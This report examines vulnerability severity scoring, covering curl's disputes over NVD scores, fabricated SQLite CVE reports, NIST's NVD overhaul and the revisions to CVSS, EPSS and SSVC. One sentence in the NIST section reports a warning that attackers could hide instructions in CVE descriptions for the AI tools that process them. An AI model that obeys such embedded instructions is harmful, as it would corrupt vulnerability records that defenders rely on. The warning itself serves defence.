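The best-known disputes involve curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, with billions of installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023) that the project requests a CVE for every confirmed vulnerability. It had done so for about 135 flaws over 25 years by March 2023, when it announced CVE-2023-27536 and rated it Low. The NVD scored the same flaw 9.8. After Stenberg complained, the NVD lowered the score to 7.5, which is still High,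 and he accused the NVD of "scaremongering".

Some other projects request CVEs only for their worst flaws. Stenberg (2023), in *nvd damage continued*, notes that the NVD can't greatly inflate scores that are already High or Critical, but he asks whether requesting CVEs only for these flaws helps users. If enough projects did this, badly calibrated scores would lead to fewer disclosures.

The same thing happened with a different scorer in December 2024. The curl project announced CVE-2024-11053 as a Low severity flaw, and within days security websites were reporting it as critical. Stenberg (2024), in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, traced the change to CISA, which had taken over much of the NVD's scoring work.

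The project has given up on CVSS. Its security team has for years used its own four severity levels, according to Heise's *Vulnerability assessment*. Stenberg writes in *CVSS is dead to us* that inflated scores lead some users to delete parts of their operating system to silence a scanner's alerts, and that some users have contracts that require them to deal with alerts within a set number of days. Gooding (2025) reports that the security team for the Go programming language has also distanced itself from CVSS.

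Stenberg's team knows the code far better than an NVD analyst, but it is judging its own product. No independent measure of severity shows which side was right. Part of the dispute comes from FIRST's instruction to assume a reasonable worst case. With billions of installations, there is probably some unusual set-up in which a minor flaw does serious damage. An analyst who scores that set-up and a maintainer who thinks of the typical user can both describe the flaw accurately and score it several points apart.

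### High scores for flaws that did not exist

In July 2026, someone used a new GitHub repository to publish a batch of vulnerability reports, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. The security company JFrog checked them and found that of 55 reports, 54 were fabricated, apparently by a language model, and one described a real bug (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). The six SQLite CVEs that JFrog examined in detail had scores from 7.5 to 9.8.

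JFrog compared each of the six reports with the source code and ran the attack code that came with it. One report cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Another attributed the problem to a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. None of the attack code caused a crash.

News coverage such as *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) emphasised that one invented flaw had scored 10 out of 10. Red Hat gave it that score but cut it to 7.6 by the next day. The NVD listed the same flaw at 9.8. According to Berger, the NVD quickly flagged the batch as critical and CISA agreed.

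Scores can be consistent without being valid. Two scorers who read the same convincing description can easily agree that it describes an attack over the network that needs no account and gives total control. Their agreement is not evidence that the flaw is severe, or even that it exists. The only CVSS metric for whether a flaw exists is Report Confidence, which is optional and which the NVD does not fill in.

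Berger notes that no stage of the process requires anyone to reproduce a bug. MITRE, which assigned these identifiers, accepts reports through a public form and barely checks who sends them. Hipp (2026), who leads SQLite's development, says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the project. The Linux company SUSE told him it had run many of the entries through Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which classified them as fabricated. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis.

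A commenter on SQLite's forum said a project can protect itself by becoming a numbering authority and controlling its own CVEs, as curl did in 2024. Hipp looked at the procedure and decided it involved too much bureaucracy. Becoming a numbering authority would also give software makers more control over which flaws in their products get an identifier and what score those flaws start with.

### NIST's practice in 2026

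Since April, NIST has prioritized flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities or found in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, but anyone can still email to ask for a score. In its reply to the inspectors, NIST said it may also intervene when a submitter's score clearly conflicts with the CVSS specification or public information.

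The inspectors had urged NIST to do less scoring and estimated that this would free about $800,000 over two years. NIST's lawyers objected that the law requires the agency to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software. The inspectors answered that the law does not specify CVSS or require NIST to calculate a score.

Fewer second scores will mean fewer public disputes like curl's, but scorers will still disagree. The change may also make scores harder to compare. A single team that scores every flaw a point too high still keeps the flaws in roughly the right order, but when hundreds of software makers each interpret Scope in their own way, the order depends partly on who made the software. NIST had defended its own scores as the nearest thing to an "apples-to-apples comparison" between vendors.

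On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information on how to rebuild the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with comments due by 13 October. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), the request asks whether current severity scoring systems are sufficient for an AI-driven environment. NIST also asks which tasks it could automate with AI and which need human review. It has already started automating some of the work. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool for adding information to CVE records, and its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a presentation of early results from using AI agents for this task.

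*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, sets out the response from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, which proposes four structural changes to the CVE system. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a guide for people writing comments, deals more directly with scoring. It recommends asking NIST to publish error rates, label which information comes from AI and which a human has reviewed, and let people appeal against a record, with a stated time for a reply. It also recommends that a human review anything that affects compliance decisions. The guide warns that attackers can influence the text of CVE descriptions, so they could hide instructions there for the AI reading them.

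An appeal process would have given Stenberg a better option than repeated emails, and human review might have caught a citation to line 3555 of a 2,706-line file. An error rate for severity scores would be harder to produce, because NIST can check a list of affected versions against the software but has no independent record of how severe each flaw is. It could publish how often two trained analysts, or two runs of its AI tool, give the same answers. That would measure consistency, and a tool that repeated the same mistake in every record could still do very well.

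## What each version of CVSS changed

The SIG has revised CVSS four times since 2005, each time in response to complaints. The revisions also changed the scores that the same flaws receive, so a 7.5 from 2010 and a 7.5 from 2026 may refer to very different problems.

### Version 1 (2005)

The designers of version 1 did not ask a wide range of organisations to review it, according to Reid and colleagues, and users soon reported problems. In *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, Mell and Scarfone (2007) tested version 1 by scoring a large set of vulnerabilities. They found it useful but identified several faults that limited its ability to measure impact, and they proposed fixes compatible with existing scores.

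Scores piled up at 7, according to details that Reid and colleagues quote. An easy remote attack scored 7.0 if it gave the attacker an ordinary user's access to the machine and 10.0 if it gave an administrator's. The level of access often depends on how the customer installed the software, and security notices do not always make it clear. Analysts seem to have avoided claiming administrator access when they were unsure.

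Version 1 also cut the score of a difficult attack by 20 per cent, and counted the work of writing the attack code as part of the difficulty. Once somebody has released a worm, that work no longer protects anyone. But the temporal metrics could only lower a score, so they could not restore the 20 per cent. A worm that had been hard to write therefore scored lower than one that had been easy to write, even if both did the same damage.

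Steve Christey of MITRE found that version 1 scored some serious flaws as low as 2.3 out of 10 when they caused a complete loss of only one of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Version 1 averaged these three impacts, so a complete loss of one gave a third of the maximum score. Requiring local access cut the resulting score by 30 per cent, to 2.3 (10 × 1/3 × 0.7).

### Version 2 (2007)

The SIG replaced the average with the product formula that James Yen had fitted to its target scores. The score for Christey's kind of flaw rose from 2.3 to 4.9. The SIG also told analysts to judge how hard an attack is once the code for it exists. It added a Medium answer for complexity and an Adjacent answer for attacks from the local network. It moved the question of whether confidentiality, integrity or availability matters most from the base score to the environmental metrics, because the answer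 depends on the owner and analysts had been inconsistent.

The spike at 7 was harder to fix. The SIG wanted ordinary and administrator access to score no more than about two points apart, because analysts often could not tell which one a flaw gave an attacker. The final formula scores them at 7.5 and 10.0.

The SIG had several organisations score the same flaws and looked for the causes of disagreement. A large one was cross-site scripting, where some analysts scored the harm to the website and others scored the harm to the visitor whose browser runs the attacker's script. In 2006 the SIG told analysts to score only the harm to the website, which was usually just a partial loss of integrity. This made the scores more consistent by excluding the harm to visitors, which is most of the harm.

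The main complaint about version 2 came from another instruction, which required analysts to rate full control of an application as only a partial loss because the rest of the machine was unharmed. As FedTech's *Inside the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Latest Update* explains, a serious flaw in an application usually scored much lower than a similar one in an operating system, even if the application held sensitive data. Version 2 also measured how many times an attacker had to log in but not what rights the login gave, and it had no separate metric for whether a victim had to click something.

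### Versions 3.0 (2015) and 3.1 (2019)

In version 3.0, the SIG measured impact on the affected software instead of the whole machine. It replaced the count of logins with Privileges Required, made User Interaction a separate metric, and separated attacks that require touching the machine from other local attacks. It added Scope so that analysts could count harm beyond the flawed software, including harm to a website's visitors. This reversed the 2006 instruction. The SIG also added the Critical severity band.

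These changes resolved the complaint about applications by raising many scores. But Gueye and Mell found that scores still clustered in the same few spikes under version 3 as under version 2. Scope also became the metric scorers agreed on least.

In version 3.1, the SIG kept the base formula and rewrote definitions, guidance and examples so that two people scoring the same flaw would more often agree. In the new user guide, FIRST also stressed that CVSS measures severity, not risk. About eighteen months after the release, Wunder and colleagues began the survey in which scorers split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope. Nobody had run the same survey on version 3.0, so the rewriting may have helped a little, but most of the inconsistency remained.

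### New metrics in version 4.0 (2023)

FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. It has eleven base metrics instead of eight. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

| Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | Attack Complexity (whether the attacker must defeat a security measure) and Attack Requirements (whether the attack needs certain conditions, such as winning a race) |
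| User Interaction: None or Required | User Interaction: None, Passive or Active |
| Scope, with one set of three impacts | No Scope; three impacts on the vulnerable system and three on subsequent systems |
| Three temporal metrics | One threat metric, Exploit Maturity |

User Interaction is Passive when the victim only does something ordinary, such as opening a web page where an attacker has stored a script. It is Active when the victim must take a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a security warning. Many of Wunder and colleagues' respondents had wanted this distinction.

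The vulnerable system is the product that contains the flaw and anything that serves only that product. Analysts rate damage to anything else under the three metrics for subsequent systems. They can therefore record a total loss for one kind of system and a slight loss for the other, whereas version 3.1 allowed only one rating for both.

In version 4.0, the SIG removed two of the temporal metrics. One was Report Confidence, so CVSS no longer has a metric for doubt about whether a flaw exists.

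Analysts can also fill in six supplemental metrics, which never affect the score. One records whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, which is one of the four facts CISA uses to set its 2026 deadlines. Another records whether the flaw could injure people. A supplier's entry there doesn't change the score, but a customer can raise the score by entering the risk of injury as an environmental metric.

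FIRST asks publishers to label each score with the metrics it uses, to discourage people from reading a base score as a measure of risk. A CVSS-B score uses only the base metrics, while a CVSS-BTE score also uses the threat and environmental metrics.

### How the SIG built the version 4.0 scores

The new base metrics allow 104,976 different strings, compared with 2,592 in version 3.1. Adding the threat and environmental metrics raises the total to about 15 million. The SIG no longer calculates scores from a number assigned to each answer. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the replacement method in six steps.

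1. **Grouping.** The SIG sorted the strings into sets of roughly equal severity. It defined three levels for how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw, two for complexity and requirements, five for impact on the vulnerable system combined with how much the owner depends on it, three for impact on subsequent systems, and three for exploit maturity. Multiplying 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 gives 270 sets.
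2. **Comparison.** Experts compared strings that represented the sets and decided which was more severe. There are 36,315 possible pairs of sets, which volunteers could manage. Fifteen million strings would make more than 100 trillion pairs.
3. **Ordering.** The SIG turned the comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the method that ranks chess players. Each comparison counts as a game, which the more severe set wins. The further one set is ahead of another on points, the more likely an expert is to call it more severe.
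4. **Band boundaries.** Members marked where Low should end and Medium begin, and so on up the ranking. Five of the SIG's more than 30 members took part, and the SIG used the average of their choices.
5. **Compression.** Each band has a fixed number of scores, such as the 20 from 7.0 to 8.9. Within each band, a program put sets with similar Elo points together until they fitted the available scores.
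6. **Interpolation.** The most severe string in a set gets the score in the lookup table. Milder strings in the set lose a little, depending on how far they are from the top of the set and how much lower the next sets down score.

The resulting scores still only rank vulnerabilities, so averaging them is no safer than before. The program fitted each band separately, so a tenth of a point may reflect a large difference in the experts' judgments in one part of the scale and a small one in another.

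### A version 4.0 score worked out

The server flaw that lets a stranger take over a program if somebody clicks a link scores 8.8 in version 3.1. In version 4.0, its User Interaction value is Active because the click is a deliberate act. Its other exploitability answers are the most severe available, including None for the new Attack Requirements metric. All three impacts on the vulnerable system are High, and all three on subsequent systems are None.

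The answers put the flaw in a set whose table score is 8.7. Level 0 is the most severe.

| Group of metrics | The flaw's answers | Level | Drop to the next set down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, privileges, user interaction | Network, None, Active | 1 | 1.7 |
| Complexity and requirements | Low, None | 0 | 1.0 |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | All High | 0 | 1.2 |
| Impact on subsequent systems | All None | 2 | No lower set |
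| Exploit maturity | Blank, treated as Attacked | 0 | 1.3 |

The most severe matching string in the set has Passive interaction, so this flaw is one step below the top of its set in the first group. That group spans four steps, so it contributes a quarter of 1.7, or 0.425. The flaw is at the top in the groups for complexity, vulnerable-system impact and exploit maturity, so each contributes 0. The calculation ignores the group that has no lower set. The average of the other four is 0.425 ÷ 4 = 0.106, and 8.7 − 0.106 = 8.594, which rounds to 8.6. FIRST and Red Hat (2023) published code for this procedure.

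### The weights still rest on opinion

Version 4.0 addresses one of the SEI researchers' objections. It no longer multiplies numeric weights such as 0.85 and 0.62, and the order of the sets comes directly from experts' comparisons. The interpolation still does some arithmetic on ordinal answers, treating the step from Network to Adjacent as equal to the step from Local to Physical, but this usually moves a score by only a few tenths.

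The new order depends on how the SIG sorted strings into sets. It did this before anyone compared the sets, so the experts could not overrule a bad grouping. Five people's choices determine where the Critical rating begins. The process still measures agreement with experts, and the guide describes no check against damage from real attacks.

In 2007, the SIG agreed that availability should count for less than confidentiality and integrity, but it gave all three the same weight. One of the grouping rules in version 4.0 puts that decision into effect. Under version 3.1, an easy remote attack scores 9.1 if it causes a total loss of any two of the three. Under version 4.0, it scores 9.3 if the losses are of confidentiality and integrity, and 8.8 if they are of confidentiality and availability.

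CERT/CC has found a way to use the grouping without the numbers. Its version takes the same sets and returns only a severity band.

### More strings, but not always more scores

Most of the 270 sets exist to handle threat and environmental answers. If an analyst leaves those answers blank, only 36 sets are possible. Nearly all published scores are base scores, so they start from one of 36 entries in the table.

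Version 4.0 separates some vulnerabilities that had the same score under version 3.1. An easy attack that steals all of a program's data used to score 7.5, as did a complete takeover that required both winning a race condition and getting a user to click. Under version 4.0, the theft scores 8.7 and the takeover still scores 7.5. But a takeover by someone with an ordinary account, which used to score 8.8, now has the same 8.7 score as the theft. Data theft and takeover with an account were both among the most common kinds of flaw in the NVD's 2021 records.

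Some new ties are worse, because version 4.0 ignores differences within a group that has no lower set. One example is remote attacks that need no account, click or special conditions and cause only limited losses. If these attacks stay within one security boundary, version 3.1 gives them 5.3, 6.5 or 7.3 for one, two or three such losses. Version 4.0 gives them all 6.9, even if they also cause limited losses elsewhere. In total, 63 different strings share that score.

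The same problem defeats one purpose of the revision. FIRST had complained that version 3.1 lowered a score by the same amount whether an attacker had to get past a defence such as memory randomisation or repeat an attack until it won a race condition, although the first is much harder. Version 4.0 records the two under separate metrics, but the difference appears only in the vector string. The score for a remote takeover that needs no account and no click drops from 9.3 to 9.2 whether the attacker has to do either one or both.

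These calculations show how the method treats possible flaws, but how much published scores cluster also depends on which flaws people report. FIRST says the only way to settle this is to count the strings analysts actually assign, and it expects that most of the 15 million possible strings will never appear.

### Consistency, risk and use

Removing Scope does not remove the question behind it, because analysts still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. The SQL injection flaw from Wunder and colleagues' survey needs an administrator's login and gives total control of a database. Under version 3.1 it scored 7.2 or 9.1, depending on Scope. Version 4.0 offers at least three readings:

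| Where the analyst records the total loss | Version 4.0 score |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable system only | 8.6 High |
| Subsequent system only | 6.4 Medium |
| Both | 9.4 Critical |

The clearer definition of a system may help analysts agree more often than they did on Scope, but when they disagree, their scores can be further apart than before. Wunder and colleagues' survey predates version 4.0, and the Commerce Department's inspectors used version 3.1 in their 2026 test, so neither shows whether scorers agree more under version 4.0.

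The threat metric became more useful in version 4.0 because it can lower a score further. Knowing that nobody has published attack code or reported an attack lowers the score for the easy data theft from 8.7 to 6.6, compared with a drop from 7.5 to 6.9 under version 3.1. FIRST made the effect larger because people had complained that base scores were too high. It says that a score with all three metric groups filled in comes much closer to measuring risk.

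This works only if customers fill in the metric. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, noted that people had until then used only the base metrics, partly because the optional ones take time and staff. SC Magazine's *CVSS 4.0 keys in on threat intelligence metrics* includes a warning that organisations without enough people will leave the new fields blank and rely on the supplier's score. A blank still counts as the worst case, so for those organisations the easy data theft is simply rated as more severe than before. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* advises them on adding the missing information but does not prescribe tools or a process.

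Adoption of version 4.0 has been slow. *SecScore* (2024), a proposal for refining the threat metric, noted that fewer vulnerabilities had version 4.0 scores than version 3.1 scores. In 2025 Koscinski and colleagues still described version 3 as the most widely used, and in September 2026 Hellsten and colleagues called version 3.1 the most widely accepted and version 4 "emerging". Qualys' rules for payment-card scans do not mention version 4.0. OWASP, however, has built its score for AI agents on version 4.0. The SIG is still improving the documentation and examples, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG*.

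### The same flaws under different versions

Hellsten and colleagues had both version 2 and version 3 scores for 113 of the flaws in their power-grid network. From version 2 to version 3, the mean rose from 6.37 to 7.55 and the median from 5.8 to 7.5. The two scores for a single flaw differed by as much as 5.7 points. The medians imply that at most 56 of the 113 flaws were High under version 2 and at least 57 were High or Critical under version 3. The actual increase in flaws rated High or above was probably much larger than one, but it cannot be calculated from the medians alone. The sample is small and comes from industrial equipment.

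Calculating scores for typical flaws shows where such shifts come from. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, gives the version 2 formula. Each flaw below affects only one program on a server, except the cross-site scripting flaw, which affects visitors' browsers.

| Flaw | Version 2 | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
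| Easy remote takeover of the program | 7.5 High | 9.8 Critical | 9.3 Critical |
| The same, but the attacker needs an ordinary account | 6.5 Medium | 8.8 High | 8.7 High |
| Remote takeover that depends on winning a narrow race | 5.1 Medium | 8.1 High | 9.2 Critical |
| Easy remote theft of all the program's data | 5.0 Medium | 7.5 High | 8.7 High |
| The same theft by someone with an ordinary account | 4.0 Medium | 6.5 Medium | 7.1 High |
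| Reflected cross-site scripting | 4.3 Medium | 6.1 Medium | 5.1 Medium |

Most of the rise in scores from version 2 to version 3.1 comes from rating full control of an application as a total loss. From version 3.1 to version 4.0, the scores for the easy takeover and the cross-site scripting flaw drop, while the score for the takeover that depends on a race condition rises by more than a point.

Moving from version 3.1 to 4.0 changes the scores of the most common flaws more than their severity bands. The typical flaws behind the five most common scores in the NVD's 2021 records all stay in the same band under version 4.0. Less common flaws can cross an important threshold. FIRST gives the example of a remote flaw that needs administrator rights and causes limited losses of confidentiality and integrity. It scores 3.8 under version 3.1, just below the payment-card industry's limit of 4.0,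 and 5.1 under version 4.0. If the card industry switched versions and kept its limit, a system that now passes its scan could fail without any change to its software.

A chart that joins scores from different versions can therefore show a trend that never happened. Suppose a company found the six flaws in the table every year and always used the latest version of CVSS. It would rate one of them High or Critical under version 2, four under version 3.1 and five under version 4.0. Its managers might conclude that its software was getting worse, or that attackers were finding more dangerous flaws. A chart of Critical flaws alone would mislead them even more, because the NVD had no Critical band for version 2 and called everything from 7.0 to 10.0 High.

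Gueye and Mell avoided this mistake by analysing version 2 and version 3 scores separately. Analysts who need a longer record can estimate the size of the jump from flaws scored under both versions. Converting version 3.1 strings to version 4.0 is harder. Someone has to reassess each flaw, because the old string does not show whether user interaction was Passive or Active, or how badly the attack damaged each system.

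Mixing CVSS versions within one month causes the same problem, but it is harder to see. Epoch AI's dataset mixes them, so some of the monthly change in its share of High and Critical flaws could come from software makers switching to version 4.0 at different times. A reader would have to separate the records by version to find out how much.

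## Exploit probabilities and decision trees as alternatives

Revisions of CVSS changed its questions and arithmetic but kept the single severity number. Two alternatives don't use a severity number. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that uses a few answers about a flaw to select an action, such as fixing it at the next routine update. Both date from 2019, and CERT/CC, where SSVC originated, describes them as parallel efforts.

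### What EPSS predicts

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of the system, which estimated the chance that a flaw would be exploited within twelve months of its disclosure. It used only 16 facts about each flaw, so anyone could calculate the estimate in a spreadsheet. In 2022, the FIRST working group in charge of EPSS shortened the period to 30 days because security teams plan their patching about a month ahead. The group also switched to a machine-learning model, which made the predictions more accurate, but users could no longer calculate them themselves.

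EPSS counts failed attempts as exploitation, according to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*. A score of 5 per cent means a 5 per cent chance that somebody will try to exploit the flaw somewhere the contributing sensors can detect it. The chance of an attempt on a particular hospital's server may be far lower.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how version 3 was trained to make these predictions. Security organisations that run intrusion detectors and honeypots supplied 6.4 million records, each showing an attempt to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day between July 2016 and December 2022. The attempts targeted 12,243 of the 192,035 CVEs published by then, or 6.4 per cent. The researchers also gathered 1,477 facts about each CVE, including its age, the maker of the software, mentions on Twitter, whether attack code was public, and the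 answers to the CVSS base metrics.

The model is a long series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before it. Training on the records identified which facts tended to precede attacks, so nobody chose their weights. Public attack code proved the most informative category. FIRST publishes new scores every day, so a flaw's score can rise soon after someone releases code to exploit it.

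To test the model, the researchers trained it on data up to October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts recorded over the next 30 days. The predicted probabilities closely matched the observed rates. The average squared error was 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 if every flaw were given the same probability of about 4 per cent.

Unlike CVSS scores, probabilities can go into further calculations. If a server has ten flaws with EPSS scores of 5 per cent each, and attempts on them are independent, the chance that someone somewhere will try to exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

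### Coverage and efficiency

FIRST judges a patching rule by its effort, coverage and efficiency. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

In October 2023, for example, 139,473 flaws had a CVSS version 3 score, and 80,024 of them scored 7.0 or more. Over the next 30 days, sensors recorded attempts to exploit 3,852 of the flaws, including 3,166 that scored 7.0 or more. A team that fixed every flaw scoring 7.0 or more would have achieved coverage of 82.2 per cent (3,166 ÷ 3,852) and efficiency of 4.0 per cent (3,166 ÷ 80,024).

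Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeats the comparison for the version released in March 2025, using about 239,000 flaws. The company now provides the data and computing for EPSS.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or more, October 2023 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS version 3, 10% or more, October 2023 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CVSS 7.0 or more, version 4 test | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
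| EPSS version 4, cut-off chosen for similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

In the version 4 test, EPSS caught about as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule with about an eighth of the work. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an overall ranking score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 5 therefore ranks flaws better, but this score does not give its coverage or efficiency at any particular cut-off.

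The developers of EPSS produced these figures, which measure CVSS on a task it was not designed for. The figures are still good evidence against using a CVSS cut-off to predict attacks, because the gap is so large. Koscinski and colleagues point out that FIRST does not share the EPSS model's code or underlying data. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the model as they can the CVSS formula, although anyone with their own records of attacks can download old EPSS scores and check them against those records.

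### What EPSS leaves out

EPSS does not measure the consequences of an attack. Fluid Attacks' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* gives the example of a flaw in vm2, a program meant to confine untrusted code. In November 2026 the flaw had a CVSS score of 10.0 and an EPSS score of 1.04 per cent. Multiplying the two would not give the risk, because CVSS scores are ordinal and have no units of harm. To calculate the risk, an organisation would have to estimate the cost of an attack on its own systems. The tests of coverage and efficiency also ignore consequences, because they count every exploited flaw equally.

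Most of the sensors look for known patterns in network traffic, so they miss attacks for which nobody has written a pattern. They usually sit where an organisation's network meets the internet, and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. A low score for a flaw in an infusion pump may therefore mean only that few sensors could have detected an attack. The sensors also cannot reliably distinguish criminals from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues think researchers account for little of the activity.

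EPSS data covers many more flaws than CISA's KEV catalogue of confirmed attacks. In December 2022, sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws, while the catalogue listed 866 in total. Fixing only the flaws in the catalogue would have covered 5.9 per cent of those with recorded attempts. Nearly half of the catalogue's flaws had no recorded attempts that month, either because attackers had moved on or because the sensors missed the attempts.

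EPSS also does not use recent attacks on a flaw as an input when scoring it. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model that did would rate flaws with no recorded attacks as safe, when many are merely unobserved, and its daily scores would reveal information that its data suppliers sell. FIRST therefore tells users to let evidence of exploitation override the score.

EPSS has no official bands or cut-offs, and organisations that set their own may need to revise them when the model changes. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a history of one flaw's scores, shows a jump from 0.04 to 0.71 per cent on the day EPSS version 5 came out. The new model is the most likely cause. An organisation with a cut-off of 0.5 per cent would have added that flaw to its queue overnight. A new version of CVSS can similarly change whether a system passes a scan.

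False information could distort the scores too. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might manipulate inputs such as GitHub and Twitter, but they knew of no case and thought using many sources would limit the effect. The fabricated SQLite reports of July 2026, which came with attack code that did not work, show how easily someone can now produce such material.

### Estimating past exploitation

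Organisations that want to override EPSS with evidence of exploitation need to know which flaws attackers have already used, and the catalogues are incomplete. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, propose estimating this from a flaw's old EPSS scores. The estimate, called LEV, takes one score from the start of each 30-day period since the flaw's first score:

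LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is an EPSS score, scaled down for the last period if that period is shorter than 30 days. One of Mell and Spring's examples is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in an add-on for WordPress websites. Its EPSS score never exceeded 16 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, but over 20 periods these probabilities combine to give a LEV of 70 per cent.

The formula assumes that a flaw's chance of being exploited in one month is independent of whether it was exploited in earlier months, which is doubtful. Suppose attackers use only the same five flaws out of a hundred every month, and the model can't tell which five. It correctly gives each flaw a 5 per cent chance every month. After 20 months attackers have still used only those five, but the formula gives every flaw a LEV of 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent.

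Mell and Spring call LEV a lower bound. They argue that past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely, so EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. But the same tendency makes the LEV formula overstate the chance that attackers have ever used a flaw. Mell and Spring say that the formula may be wrong to assume independence, and that its margin of error is unknown.

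Mell and Spring's totals depend heavily on the period covered. For the 66,125 CVEs published since EPSS version 3 began in March 2023, LEV implies that attackers had used 1.5 per cent by January 2025. For all 273,979 CVEs, it implies 14.6 per cent, partly because attackers have had longer to use the older flaws and partly because the older scores are less accurate. LEV is also a poor substitute for CISA's catalogue, since even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 10 per cent would include at most about 60 per cent of the flaws in it. Mell and Spring suggest using LEV to find flaws that the catalogue may have missed.

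To test the estimate properly, they asked companies for records of when, if ever, attackers first exploited each flaw. They wanted most of the flaws, ideally about 95 per cent, to have no known exploitation, because a test on exploited flaws alone could not reveal false alarms.

### How an SSVC tree works

SSVC gives software makers and the companies that run their software separate decision trees, because they make different decisions and need different information. A maker decides how urgently to write a patch, and a company running the software decides how urgently to install it. Hellsten and colleagues say a maker might consider the impact on customers, while a company running the software might consider how exposed its machines are. *Enumerating Action Priority*, part of the SSVC documentation, defines three of the possible outcomes: scheduled (fixed during normal maintenance), out-of-cycle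 (fixed at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) and immediate (fixed using all resources, with normal work stopped if necessary).

CISA uses a tree adapted for the US government. It has four questions, which SSVC calls decision points:

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attack code is public or attackers are using the flaw | None; Public proof of concept; Active |
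| Automatable | Whether an attacker could automate the attack | No; Yes |
| Technical impact | How much control the attacker gains | Partial; Total |
| Mission and well-being | How much essential work or the public would suffer | Low; Medium; High |

The tree has four outcomes. Track means fixing the flaw at the next routine update, and Track\* adds closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

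The server flaw from the worked example lets a stranger take over a machine with one message, so it is automatable and its technical impact is total. At the hospital, it affects the appointment system, which the hospital can't easily do without, so the answer for mission and well-being is High. On the engineering firm's test machine, the answer is Low. The outcome then depends on what attackers are doing:

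| Exploitation | Hospital | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attend | Track |
| Public proof of concept | Attend | Track |
| Active | Act | Attend |

CVSS gives this flaw a base score of 9.8 in both places. SSVC gives them different priorities, though not perfectly. Attend seems too urgent for the firm's machine, which has no outside connection, but CISA's tree does not include exposure as a factor. The SSVC tree for companies that run software does include it, as do CISA's 2026 patching deadlines. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* says CISA's tree may suit organisations that must consider how flaws affect others, and refers other organisations to the SEI's white paper for alternatives.

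### Choosing outcomes without arithmetic

CISA's four decision points have 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations of answers, and each combination has an outcome. The designers therefore never had to say how much worse Active is than Public proof of concept, or how many points of impact it is worth. The answers remain ordinal labels, which the tree uses only to look up the outcome.

This method works only with a few coarse questions. One more question with three answers would turn 36 rows into 108, and nobody could assign outcomes by hand to the 104,976 base strings of CVSS version 4.0. Koscinski and colleagues also found that having only four outcomes leaves large groups of vulnerabilities tied.

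The main objection to SSVC is that its designers still had to judge priorities, which they built into the rows of a decision tree instead of numerical weights. In CISA's tree, no flaw reaches Act unless attackers are already using it. Until then, a flaw that could shut down a hospital gets Attend at most, even if attackers could automate the exploit. The designers chose this policy, just as they might choose a rule that adds two points for reliability, and the tree itself provides no evidence that it leads to better patching decisions than another policy would.

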